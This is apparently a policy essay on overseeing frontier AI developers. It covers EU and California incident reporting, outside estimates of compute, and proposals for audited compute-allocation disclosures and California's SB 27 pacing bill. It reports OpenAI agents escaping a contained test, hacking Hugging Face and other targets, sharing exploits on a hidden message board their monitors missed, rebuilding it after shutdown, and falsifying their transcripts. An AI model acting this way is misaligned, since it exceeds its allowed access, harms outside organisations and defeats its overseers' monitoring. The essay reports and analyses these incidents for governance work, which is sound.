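In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission can fine the companies for a misleading answer to a formal request, which gives them a stronger reason to be accurate. By mid-October, the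 Commission had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine.

### What OpenAI's notice produced

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news article, quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The EU therefore learned early of an incident that California decided did not qualify for a report. The Commission has not published OpenAI's notice, so outsiders cannot judge how much it disclosed or whether it met the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks.

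#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required the notice. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and he reads Article 55 as covering only models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the main model was unreleased.

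But the incident involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the unreleased one. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

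Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. That seems the better reading, mainly because of GPT-5.6 Sol's role. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident, even if the damage had been the same.

A separate problem is whether the incident counts as serious. The Code lists cyberattacks, but the Act's definition does not, so a company that had not signed the Code could argue that breaking into a server was not "serious harm to property".

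#### Incidents that fell between the rules

Two other incidents suggest that OpenAI interpreted the duty narrowly. Independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. A Commission spokesperson said in September that OpenAI had not filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

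The other incident concerned the German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked, leaving about 18,000 posts there over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says, citing Reuters, that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the incident. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report it. Both seem to rely on the same remarks by the Commission in early September, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant. A public register of incident reports would let anyone check whether OpenAI had reported it, even if the register listed only the company, the date and the type of incident.

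The Next Web also notes that the Code has no obvious deadline for an incident like this one, in which models behaved in unintended ways but caused no measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the incident, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident does not start if the developer's monitoring misses it. Küsters describes the same weakness in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's monitors did not catch the agents sharing exploits with each other, and staff found out about two months later because heavy traffic had caused an outage.

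#### What the duty did not require

GovAI's brief on incident reporting points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. METR could investigate only under conditions OpenAI set. Under the Code, OpenAI would write the root-cause analysis in the final report itself. If it blamed a software flaw and played down the failure of its monitors, the AI Office would have to notice the omission and ask about it.

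The AI Office could appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Act does not require it to do so after a serious incident. In this case, the experts, like METR, could not have queried the main model. An investigation would also have to cover the company's logs, monitoring and staff decisions. The AI Office can request documents on these subjects, but Article 92 is designed for evaluating models.

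Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. He wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in separate guidance, how companies should report incidents that happen before release. That would be the quickest fix, but a clarification in the Code would bind only signatories, and guidance cannot override the Act's exemption for research and testing.

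The notice also did little to help other developers. A company running similar tests in July would have benefited from knowing that agents could turn an internal software tool into a shared message board, and that they rebuilt the board within two days of OpenAI shutting it down. OpenAI staff described this at a security conference in Las Vegas on August 5, according to Küsters, but the EU's reporting rules did not require them to do so.

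## Evidence from cloud providers, satellites and company filings

The incident files held by the EU and California depend largely on what developers choose to report. Some evidence exists without developers' cooperation, because a large training run needs expensive chips, buildings to house them and enough electricity for a city. These leave records in suppliers' bills and local permits, and the buildings appear in satellite photographs that anyone can buy.

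### What chip and cloud suppliers know

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Each of these companies knows which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long. In the invented example where a developer reported 87 days of training but its logs showed 110, a cloud company's bill for 110 days would have revealed the gap without the developer's help.

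A cloud company can also get some indication of whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer users' questions, without reading the customer's data, by measuring how much power the servers draw and how much traffic passes between them. Chips on a single training run exchange data constantly and tend to stay busy for weeks, while the load on chips that answer users' questions usually rises and falls over the day. These measurements aren't conclusive, since a model generating training data around the clock could resemble either.

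Hardly any of this evidence becomes public, but suppliers sometimes give hints in their financial reports. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company or give an amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that it was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

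A single supplier may also see only part of a developer's work. If a developer did a model's main training run at one cloud company and the post-training at another, the total compute could pass a reporting threshold without either company's records showing it.

### Proposals to make cloud companies report

Banks have to confirm who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Several proposals would give cloud companies similar duties, so that officials would learn about very large training runs under way from someone other than the developer.

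In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including whoever ultimately owned an account, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had 15 days to report that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would have been third-party records, unlike the information Commerce was collecting from developers themselves.

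But the rule covered only foreign customers, so Amazon would not have had to report anything about Anthropic. A cloud company would also have struggled to judge what a customer's model could do without relying on another self-report from the customer.

Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order. Unlike the training reports, the identity checks were based on an order Trump signed in 2021, so Commerce could still finalise that part of the rule.

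Even a complete set of customer checks would miss developers that use their own data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get most of their computing from their parent companies, so a report from Google's cloud business about Google DeepMind would be Google reporting on itself. Anthropic may also become harder to observe. It plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and has agreed to lease $161 billion of equipment from the chip company Broadcom. A supplier like Broadcom knows what equipment it delivered but may know little about how the customer uses it.

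### Estimating a data centre's capacity from above

A developer can't easily hide an AI data center, because the chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses these images, along with permits and company statements, to estimate a site's computing capacity. The consultancy SemiAnalysis does similar work but sells the results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

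One of Epoch's examples is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, where an aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how a unit's size and fans relate to the heat it can remove. With this model, Epoch estimated that the seven towers can remove a total of 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat.

Epoch then found a permit that put the cooling system's capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

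144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 = about 212 million watts, or 212 MW

The estimate from the photograph was within 1% of the figure in the permit.

To get from cooling to chips, Epoch first allows for the heat that comes from lighting and power supplies. It then divides the remaining power by the amount each chip and its supporting equipment would use. It expresses the result in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second. Elsewhere, Epoch estimates that Google's recent AI chips provide about 1,009 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the Omaha building held only such chips, and 10% of the computing equipment's power were added for other sources of heat, then:

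210.5 ÷ 1.1 × 1,009 = about 193,000 H100-equivalents

The 10% is an assumption, and this last step is an illustration of the method, not Epoch's published figure for the building.

Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Omaha, that would mean between about 138,000 and 270,000 H100-equivalents, before allowing for uncertainty about the type of chip. When Epoch compared its cooling model with other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using those same values, so testing it on other sites would be a fairer check of its accuracy.

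Analysts can also misread an image. Epoch once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Permits help with some of these problems. Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. But plans change, and many local authorities do not put permits online. Epoch compared six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

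The method is much less effective at finding secret data centres. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The search often starts with news reports or company announcements, so it could easily miss a site that nobody has mentioned.

### Working out which company uses the chips

Even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity may not identify its user, because companies often keep rental agreements secret. Epoch therefore combines several kinds of evidence to estimate how much computing each leading developer has. These are its figures for the end of 2025:

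| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Some of these estimates are less independent than they appear. The OpenAI figure is based on OpenAI's own statement that it had about 1.9 GW of computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million, which is very close to the first. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method gave 384,000.

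The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. This evidence is not ideal because OpenAI is a rival. The estimate implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but press reports suggest that Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch's possible explanations include cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

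Better outside evidence comes from a large Amazon data center campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic. Epoch estimates that the campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Anthropic used nearly all of that capacity, its total compute could not have been much lower, regardless of what OpenAI told its investors.

### The missing figures on training compute

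A developer's total capacity sets only a loose limit on the training compute of any one model. If the OpenAI chips in the table ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours, or roughly 10²⁸ in 90 days. An outsider could therefore reject a claim that OpenAI had used 10²⁹ operations in 90 days, but could not tell whether a model had used 10²⁶ or 10²⁷.

Developers could resolve uncertainty about their training compute by publishing the figure, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI companies' transparency, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Training compute was one of the topics companies were most secretive about.

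The gap is worst for the most capable models. In December 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) presented a timeline of leading models with no company-reported compute figures. For almost all the models from the past year, researchers did not have even a rough estimate. Existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If the estimate for a model were 10²⁶, the true figure could be as low as 3 × 10²⁴, well under the EU's threshold, or as high as 3 × 10²⁷, far above the old US threshold.

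*AI leaders say they want transparency*, a longer Our World in Data article by Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), argues that companies should have to publish these figures. The main reason it gives is that outsiders can't tell how much of AI's recent progress came from more computing and how much from better methods. Shortages of chips and electricity may eventually slow progress if it came mostly from computing, but if it came mostly from better methods, it could continue quickly without those resources, leaving governments less time to react. The companies already have the numbers, so they could publish them immediately.

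METR relied on internal figures of this kind to study Anthropic's acceleration. If companies published them, outsiders could attempt similar analyses of every developer.

But the figures would not fully separate the two causes, because finding better methods also takes computing. Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs. If companies published figures only for the final runs, improvements from those experiments could seem to have needed hardly any computing. Companies would also have to count computing in the same way, as one reader pointed out under Ritchie's post.

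Compute figures can reveal a company's research strategy, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledged, so Ritchie and colleagues go too far when they write that there is "no good reason" to withhold the numbers. The concern is much weaker for a model that is already on sale than for one still in training, so publishing the total at release seems a reasonable compromise. The total would still be self-reported, and outside estimates are too rough to expose a false figure unless it is very far off.

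### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Financial law already requires some disclosure about computing. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a detailed account of its business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can be liable if the account is materially false. Anthropic filed its account on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results on November 2.

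*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave outsiders their first audited annual accounts for the company. The 2026 results in the filing are unaudited, and the SEC does not vouch for any of the filing, according to its cover page.

Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Outsiders can use that figure to roughly estimate capacity. If each H100-equivalent cost $2 an hour, the money would have paid for about 4.5 billion chip-hours, enough to run about a million H100-equivalents continuously for the 4,344 hours from January through June.

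This is close to Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million for the end of 2025, although Anthropic was growing so fast that one would expect a higher number. The $2 price is a guess based on 2024 rental prices, and some of the money went to things other than chips. Still, the calculation makes it unlikely that Epoch's estimate was wrong by a factor of five.

The November amendment put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $121.3 billion of this was for Google's cloud. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total.

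In the amendment, Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a point at which its safety policy requires additional measures. This warning would clearly interest a safety regulator, but investors received it because faster AI research could affect the business. Securities law does not require a company to explain how its unreleased models behave or to show that its monitoring of them works.

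Strauss and O'Reilly describe several omissions that matter even to investors. Anthropic did not disclose how much it pays each of its main cloud partners, how much of its contracted computing capacity those partners have delivered, or how many tokens its models process for customers. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require more disclosure and set common definitions, as it does for oil and gas companies, which must report their production and its costs.

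These additions would also help people who care about safety. They could compare payments to each supplier with the suppliers' own accounts, and delivered capacity would show what Anthropic can use now rather than what it hopes to use in ten years. But a company that does not sell shares to the public may not have to file anything comparable. Google and Meta file accounts for the whole company, which makes it hard to pick out their AI labs' spending.

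### Why capacity says little about behaviour

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these sources miss. OpenAI's agents used computers that OpenAI was already running, so satellite images would have shown the same cooling fans before and after the attack, and the bill for the chips would have looked much like the previous month's. Neither could have revealed that the agents had escaped a test or falsified their transcripts.

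Outside evidence is more useful for finding computers that a developer has not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as a separate job from checking what declared computers are doing, and argue that a reliable system has to do both. They consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods, such as interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring devices attached to the chips. Power meters inside a data centre, for example, could help check whether a developer's declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. Most of these devices still need development, and someone would have to install them on site.

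## Proposals for audited reports of computing use

Outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power a developer has from satellite images and suppliers' bills, but these don't show how the developer uses it. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, proposed that developers regularly publish a breakdown of their computing use and let an independent auditor check it. The group calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

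The group wants these reports because it wants to slow, or "pace," AI development. The idea became prominent on July 28, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* included an early version of the compute proposal. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divided its computing. Anthropic reported these figures itself, though it said it planned for embedded evaluators to monitor such figures.

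### How a company would produce the figures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. Dean and Larsen published the paper quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, measured in chip-hours. One chip running for one hour is one chip-hour. Every entry would give the type of chip and the time, and the other details would depend on the kind of work:

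| Kind of work | What else the log would record |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, code and data, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any research jobs the model launched |
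| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and the job it watches |

The links between jobs matter because agents now start many jobs themselves. If an engineer asked an agent to improve a training method and the agent launched 200 experiments, an auditor could follow the links from the request to all 200. The log would have no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their text.

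The company would then convert its different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The ratio it chooses can change the result a lot. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours on research using an older chip and 1,000 hours serving customers using a newer one. If the newer chip counts as two older ones, research takes up 1,000 of 3,000 hours, or 33%. If it counts as three, research takes up 25%. A company could honestly use either ratio, because a new chip may be twice as fast at arithmetic but have three times the memory speed. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, so readers would at least notice if a company changed them.

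Next, the company would use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they improve its models' capabilities. It would also estimate how much of its computing power sat idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment not yet running.

Finally, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 research projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. The company would pick these at random, giving larger projects a higher chance. If a misclassified project used 10% of the computing in that category, the chance that all 30 picks would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. For a project that used 2%, the chance is about 55%. Even if the project were picked,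 readers would have to recognise from a short description that it was in the wrong category.

Dean and Larsen want companies to report their computing use through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. Companies would first report the figures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later in financial reports or under a dedicated law. Dean and Larsen expect that executives and directors would then check their company's numbers much more carefully to avoid signing something false.

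### From 66% to 20%

The proposal includes an invented company's report, and a second version after the company has shifted most of its research computing to other uses:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total that improves capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
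| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is the 20% total minus the 19% for research, and does not itself appear in the proposal. Customer use counts toward the total when a company trains on the results, because the same computing then both serves a customer and improves the next model.

The company in the example would cut its capabilities computing by about 70% and have more than twice as much computing for its customers, which makes the idea easier to win support for than a pause. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg drew interest by suggesting that Meta might shift more of its computing from research to running its products. Leicht adds that a cynic might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

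### Which work improves capabilities

The percentages depend on which work is counted, and nobody has defined that precisely. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models internally to help with any of these. They accept that many cases are borderline.

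Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still have this effect when companies reorganise or relabel their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on whether a project falls under the definition, even if they disagree about how useful the project is.

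A definition that counts everything an AI company does would easily pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their computing on safety, and because they think public access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude some work, including narrow safety projects and narrow product development, but would consider dropping these exclusions if they caused too many disputes.

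In doubtful cases, they prefer to over-count work that speeds up AI progress, because they think classing such work as harmless is much worse than the opposite mistake. They also treat activities that use very little computing as negligible, which avoids arguments about small projects.

A safety team might build a test that detects when a model writes insecure code. Using the test only to decide whether to release a model looks like safety work, but rewarding models during training for passing it makes them better programmers. Under Westover and Sheffield's approach, an auditor who could not tell how the company was using the test should count the project as capabilities work.

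That is a sensible way to prevent evasion, but under a cap, any safety project that counts as capabilities work has to compete with the company's most profitable research for the same small allowance. Managers would probably cut some of those safety projects first. A separate minimum for safety spending would help, though it would need its own definition of safety work.

### What an audit could miss

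In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to check that the computing they can see was used as the company claims, and that there is no other computing they can't see. The scheme's main weaknesses are that the auditor could miss misclassified work or undisclosed computing power.

Both failures can happen without elaborate fraud. A manager under pressure to stay below a limit may sincerely describe a mixed project as safety work. A company may leave out computing that a partner does for it because nobody thought of it as the company's own. Dean and Larsen warn about both this kind of drift and deliberate deception by executives, and recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing these things. They also warn that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

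They think their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies were under significant pressure to evade the limit. This estimate for a future audit is ambitious, because such an audit would probably require at least the third of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, which was not yet feasible in January.

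The effect of a 6% error on a 15% cap depends on whether the 6% is a share of all the company's computing or of the figure it reported. In the first case, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. In the second, it could be using at most 15.9%, and the error would hardly matter.

A regulator should plan for the worse case. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% of the total is 60,000 chips. At 40% of full speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. The regulator could allow for this by holding companies to a reported figure of 9%, but honest companies would then have to do much less research than the cap was meant to permit.

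### Why most slowdown rules would need this record

Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI down would need a record of computing use, even if the rule never mentioned computing. Suppose the law required a company to wait three months before using a new model in its own research. To enforce this, officials would have to know that none of the company's internal jobs were running the model. That would require them to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs and to know that they had seen every job.

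The same problem arises with safety rules. Officials could require a company to monitor all its agents, but the company might do so only on the machines that inspectors knew about. If a company failed to meet a safety standard, officials would have to stop it from training until it did, and they could not confirm that it had stopped without knowing what its chips were doing. Lifland makes an exception for the most extreme option, switching the chips off. He says he has medium confidence in the overall argument.

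The argument is strongest for limits on what happens inside a company. Officials can enforce a rule that a model must pass certain tests before going on sale without the computing record, because they can test the model themselves and fine a company that sells one that fails. They would need the record only if they also wanted to control what the company did with the model before release. The argument also supports giving the figures to an auditor or regulator, not necessarily to the public. Lifland says public disclosure would be ideal but is less essential.

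He also explains why the group wants to limit research as a whole, not only large training runs. If a company had to delay training but could keep improving its methods, it would build up a stock of unused ideas, which he calls a "software overhang". Someone could steal these ideas during the delay. Once officials approved the next run, the company could apply them all at once, and progress would jump.

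### Whether a 15% cap would buy a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period when AI systems improve their successors at a rapidly increasing pace. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system.

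A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting capabilities computing from 66% to 15% of the total reduces it by a factor of 4.4. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's total computing power grew by a factor of 3.2 to 4.5 in 2025. If a company kept growing at that rate under the cap, its capabilities computing would return to its starting level in about 12 to 15 months. It would then stay 12 to 15 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

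This works only under some generous assumptions:

- **Research speed depends mainly on computing.** If researchers can keep finding better methods with fewer experiments, the delay will be shorter.
- **Every leading developer is under the cap.** Otherwise, one that is not could get there first.
- **The cap starts early enough.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, all expect AI that outperforms human AI researchers in 2027, and one member of their group puts the most likely date around May.
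- **Companies don't respond by buying chips faster.** A percentage cap lets a company do more research whenever its total computing grows.

The last assumption also affects fairness between companies. A company with a large customer business could do a lot of research within 15% of its computing, while a young company with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out.

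Leicht grants that limits on computing are easy to measure and agree on, but his main objection is that they seem fairly easy to game. He describes two other ways to pace AI. "Safety gates" would require developers to meet a safety standard before going further, and "speed limits" would allow only so much progress in a given period. He thinks pacing AI sustainably means combining all three in sequence. The AI Futures Project accepts that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, but it prefers limits on computing, partly because risk assessments are subjective and therefore easier for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse.

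Others would measure the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Developers would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures.

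A limit based on loss would not require anyone to decide which of a company's thousands of jobs count as capabilities research. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep making a model much more useful for AI research without changing its loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

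The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doubts that governments should slow AI down yet. In August, IFP warned that doing so could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures for diseases. It suggested deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous, and acting only if a company crossed one of those thresholds. The company would then have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as serving customers or developing applications. This seems a reasonable way to avoid the harms of a slowdown until one is necessary. But officials would need a record of computing use to tell whether a company had moved its resources, and they would need to build the system for keeping that record before any company crossed a threshold.

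### How ready the technology is

An audit inside one country can rely partly on ordinary methods. Auditors can compare logs with suppliers' bills, courts can demand documents, and employees can report false figures. The United Nations listed the amount and allocation of computing among the things that inspectors could verify in 2025 or soon after.

Countries that don't trust each other need stronger evidence, because a government may be helping its own companies cheat. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get it:

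1. security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
4. protected channels for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

The last three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that a determined country could probably get around the first three until researchers made substantial progress. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss such methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the event's co-host FAR.AI. They focused on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights or a company's machines.

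#### An experiment with electrical current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging recent results. Kimpson put a sensing coil around the supply to a GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI work, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. He then fitted a detector using only data from the permitted activities, idling and running a model, so it had to identify training as unfamiliar without having been fitted to any examples of it.

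The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When he alternated hidden training with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine readings from many chips.

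The detector also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work to learn from. If that recording were corrupted, the detector could miss hidden training, so someone independent would have to supervise the recording process.

Even a perfect version would only distinguish training a model from running one. It would not separate an agent doing AI research from an agent helping a customer, because both involve running a model, and only the research would normally count toward a cap on capabilities work.

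#### Proving which model did the work

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a different approach, which uses cryptography to prove that a particular response came from the model a company had committed to. Inspectors could use such proofs to check whether companies follow pacing rules. For example, if a law barred a company from using its newest model in research, the company could prove that an older model had produced the work. The proofs would cover only the responses they came with, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the company's computing.

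Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on methods that show only that chips are running permitted models. These methods could support a complete pause in training. Checking that training stays within an agreed limit is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. A 15% cap allows some training, so it would also need this harder check.

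For now, an international agreement would have to be much blunter. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let countries turn the data centres back on for permitted work. Countries would then give up much less by joining a treaty, which is a good reason to develop the tools before one is agreed. The AI Futures Project wants to start with rules inside the United States and move to an international system as soon as that is feasible.

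### California's SB 27

Within weeks, on December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the first major bill based on these ideas, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors are the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

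Lifland and colleagues give a detailed account of the bill. They support it and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they also describe its weaknesses at length. Its main limits would apply to "very large" developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From April 1, 2027, these companies would face two restrictions:

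- **A cap on research computing.** Only a certain percentage of a company's computing could go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A delay on internal use.** For a set period after a company last changed a model's weights, it could train, test or sell the model, or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements in how it builds models.

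The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the delay, so nobody can say how much it would slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues think it might gain about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. They like combining a cap with a delay because the cap would have an immediate effect, while the delay would work better once AI systems were doing most of the research.

Data Governance Signal reports that from July 2027, Cal OES, the emergency office that already receives California's incident reports, could set further limits on the rate of progress and require a minimum share of computing for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

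#### The reports behind the cap

SB 27 would make the largest developers publish monthly "frontier visibility reports". These would cover how each developer divided its computing, what its models could do, and how much employees thought AI was speeding up their work. California now gets only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so the reports would be a big improvement.

But the bill would not require independent verification of the reports until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. California would be enforcing the cap with self-reports during the period when the AI Futures Project expects it to matter most.

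Each developer could also choose how to measure its computing operations. As in the example of the older and newer chips, two reasonable methods can give quite different percentages for the same work, and a company close to the cap would prefer the lower percentage. A standard conversion table would fix this fairly easily.

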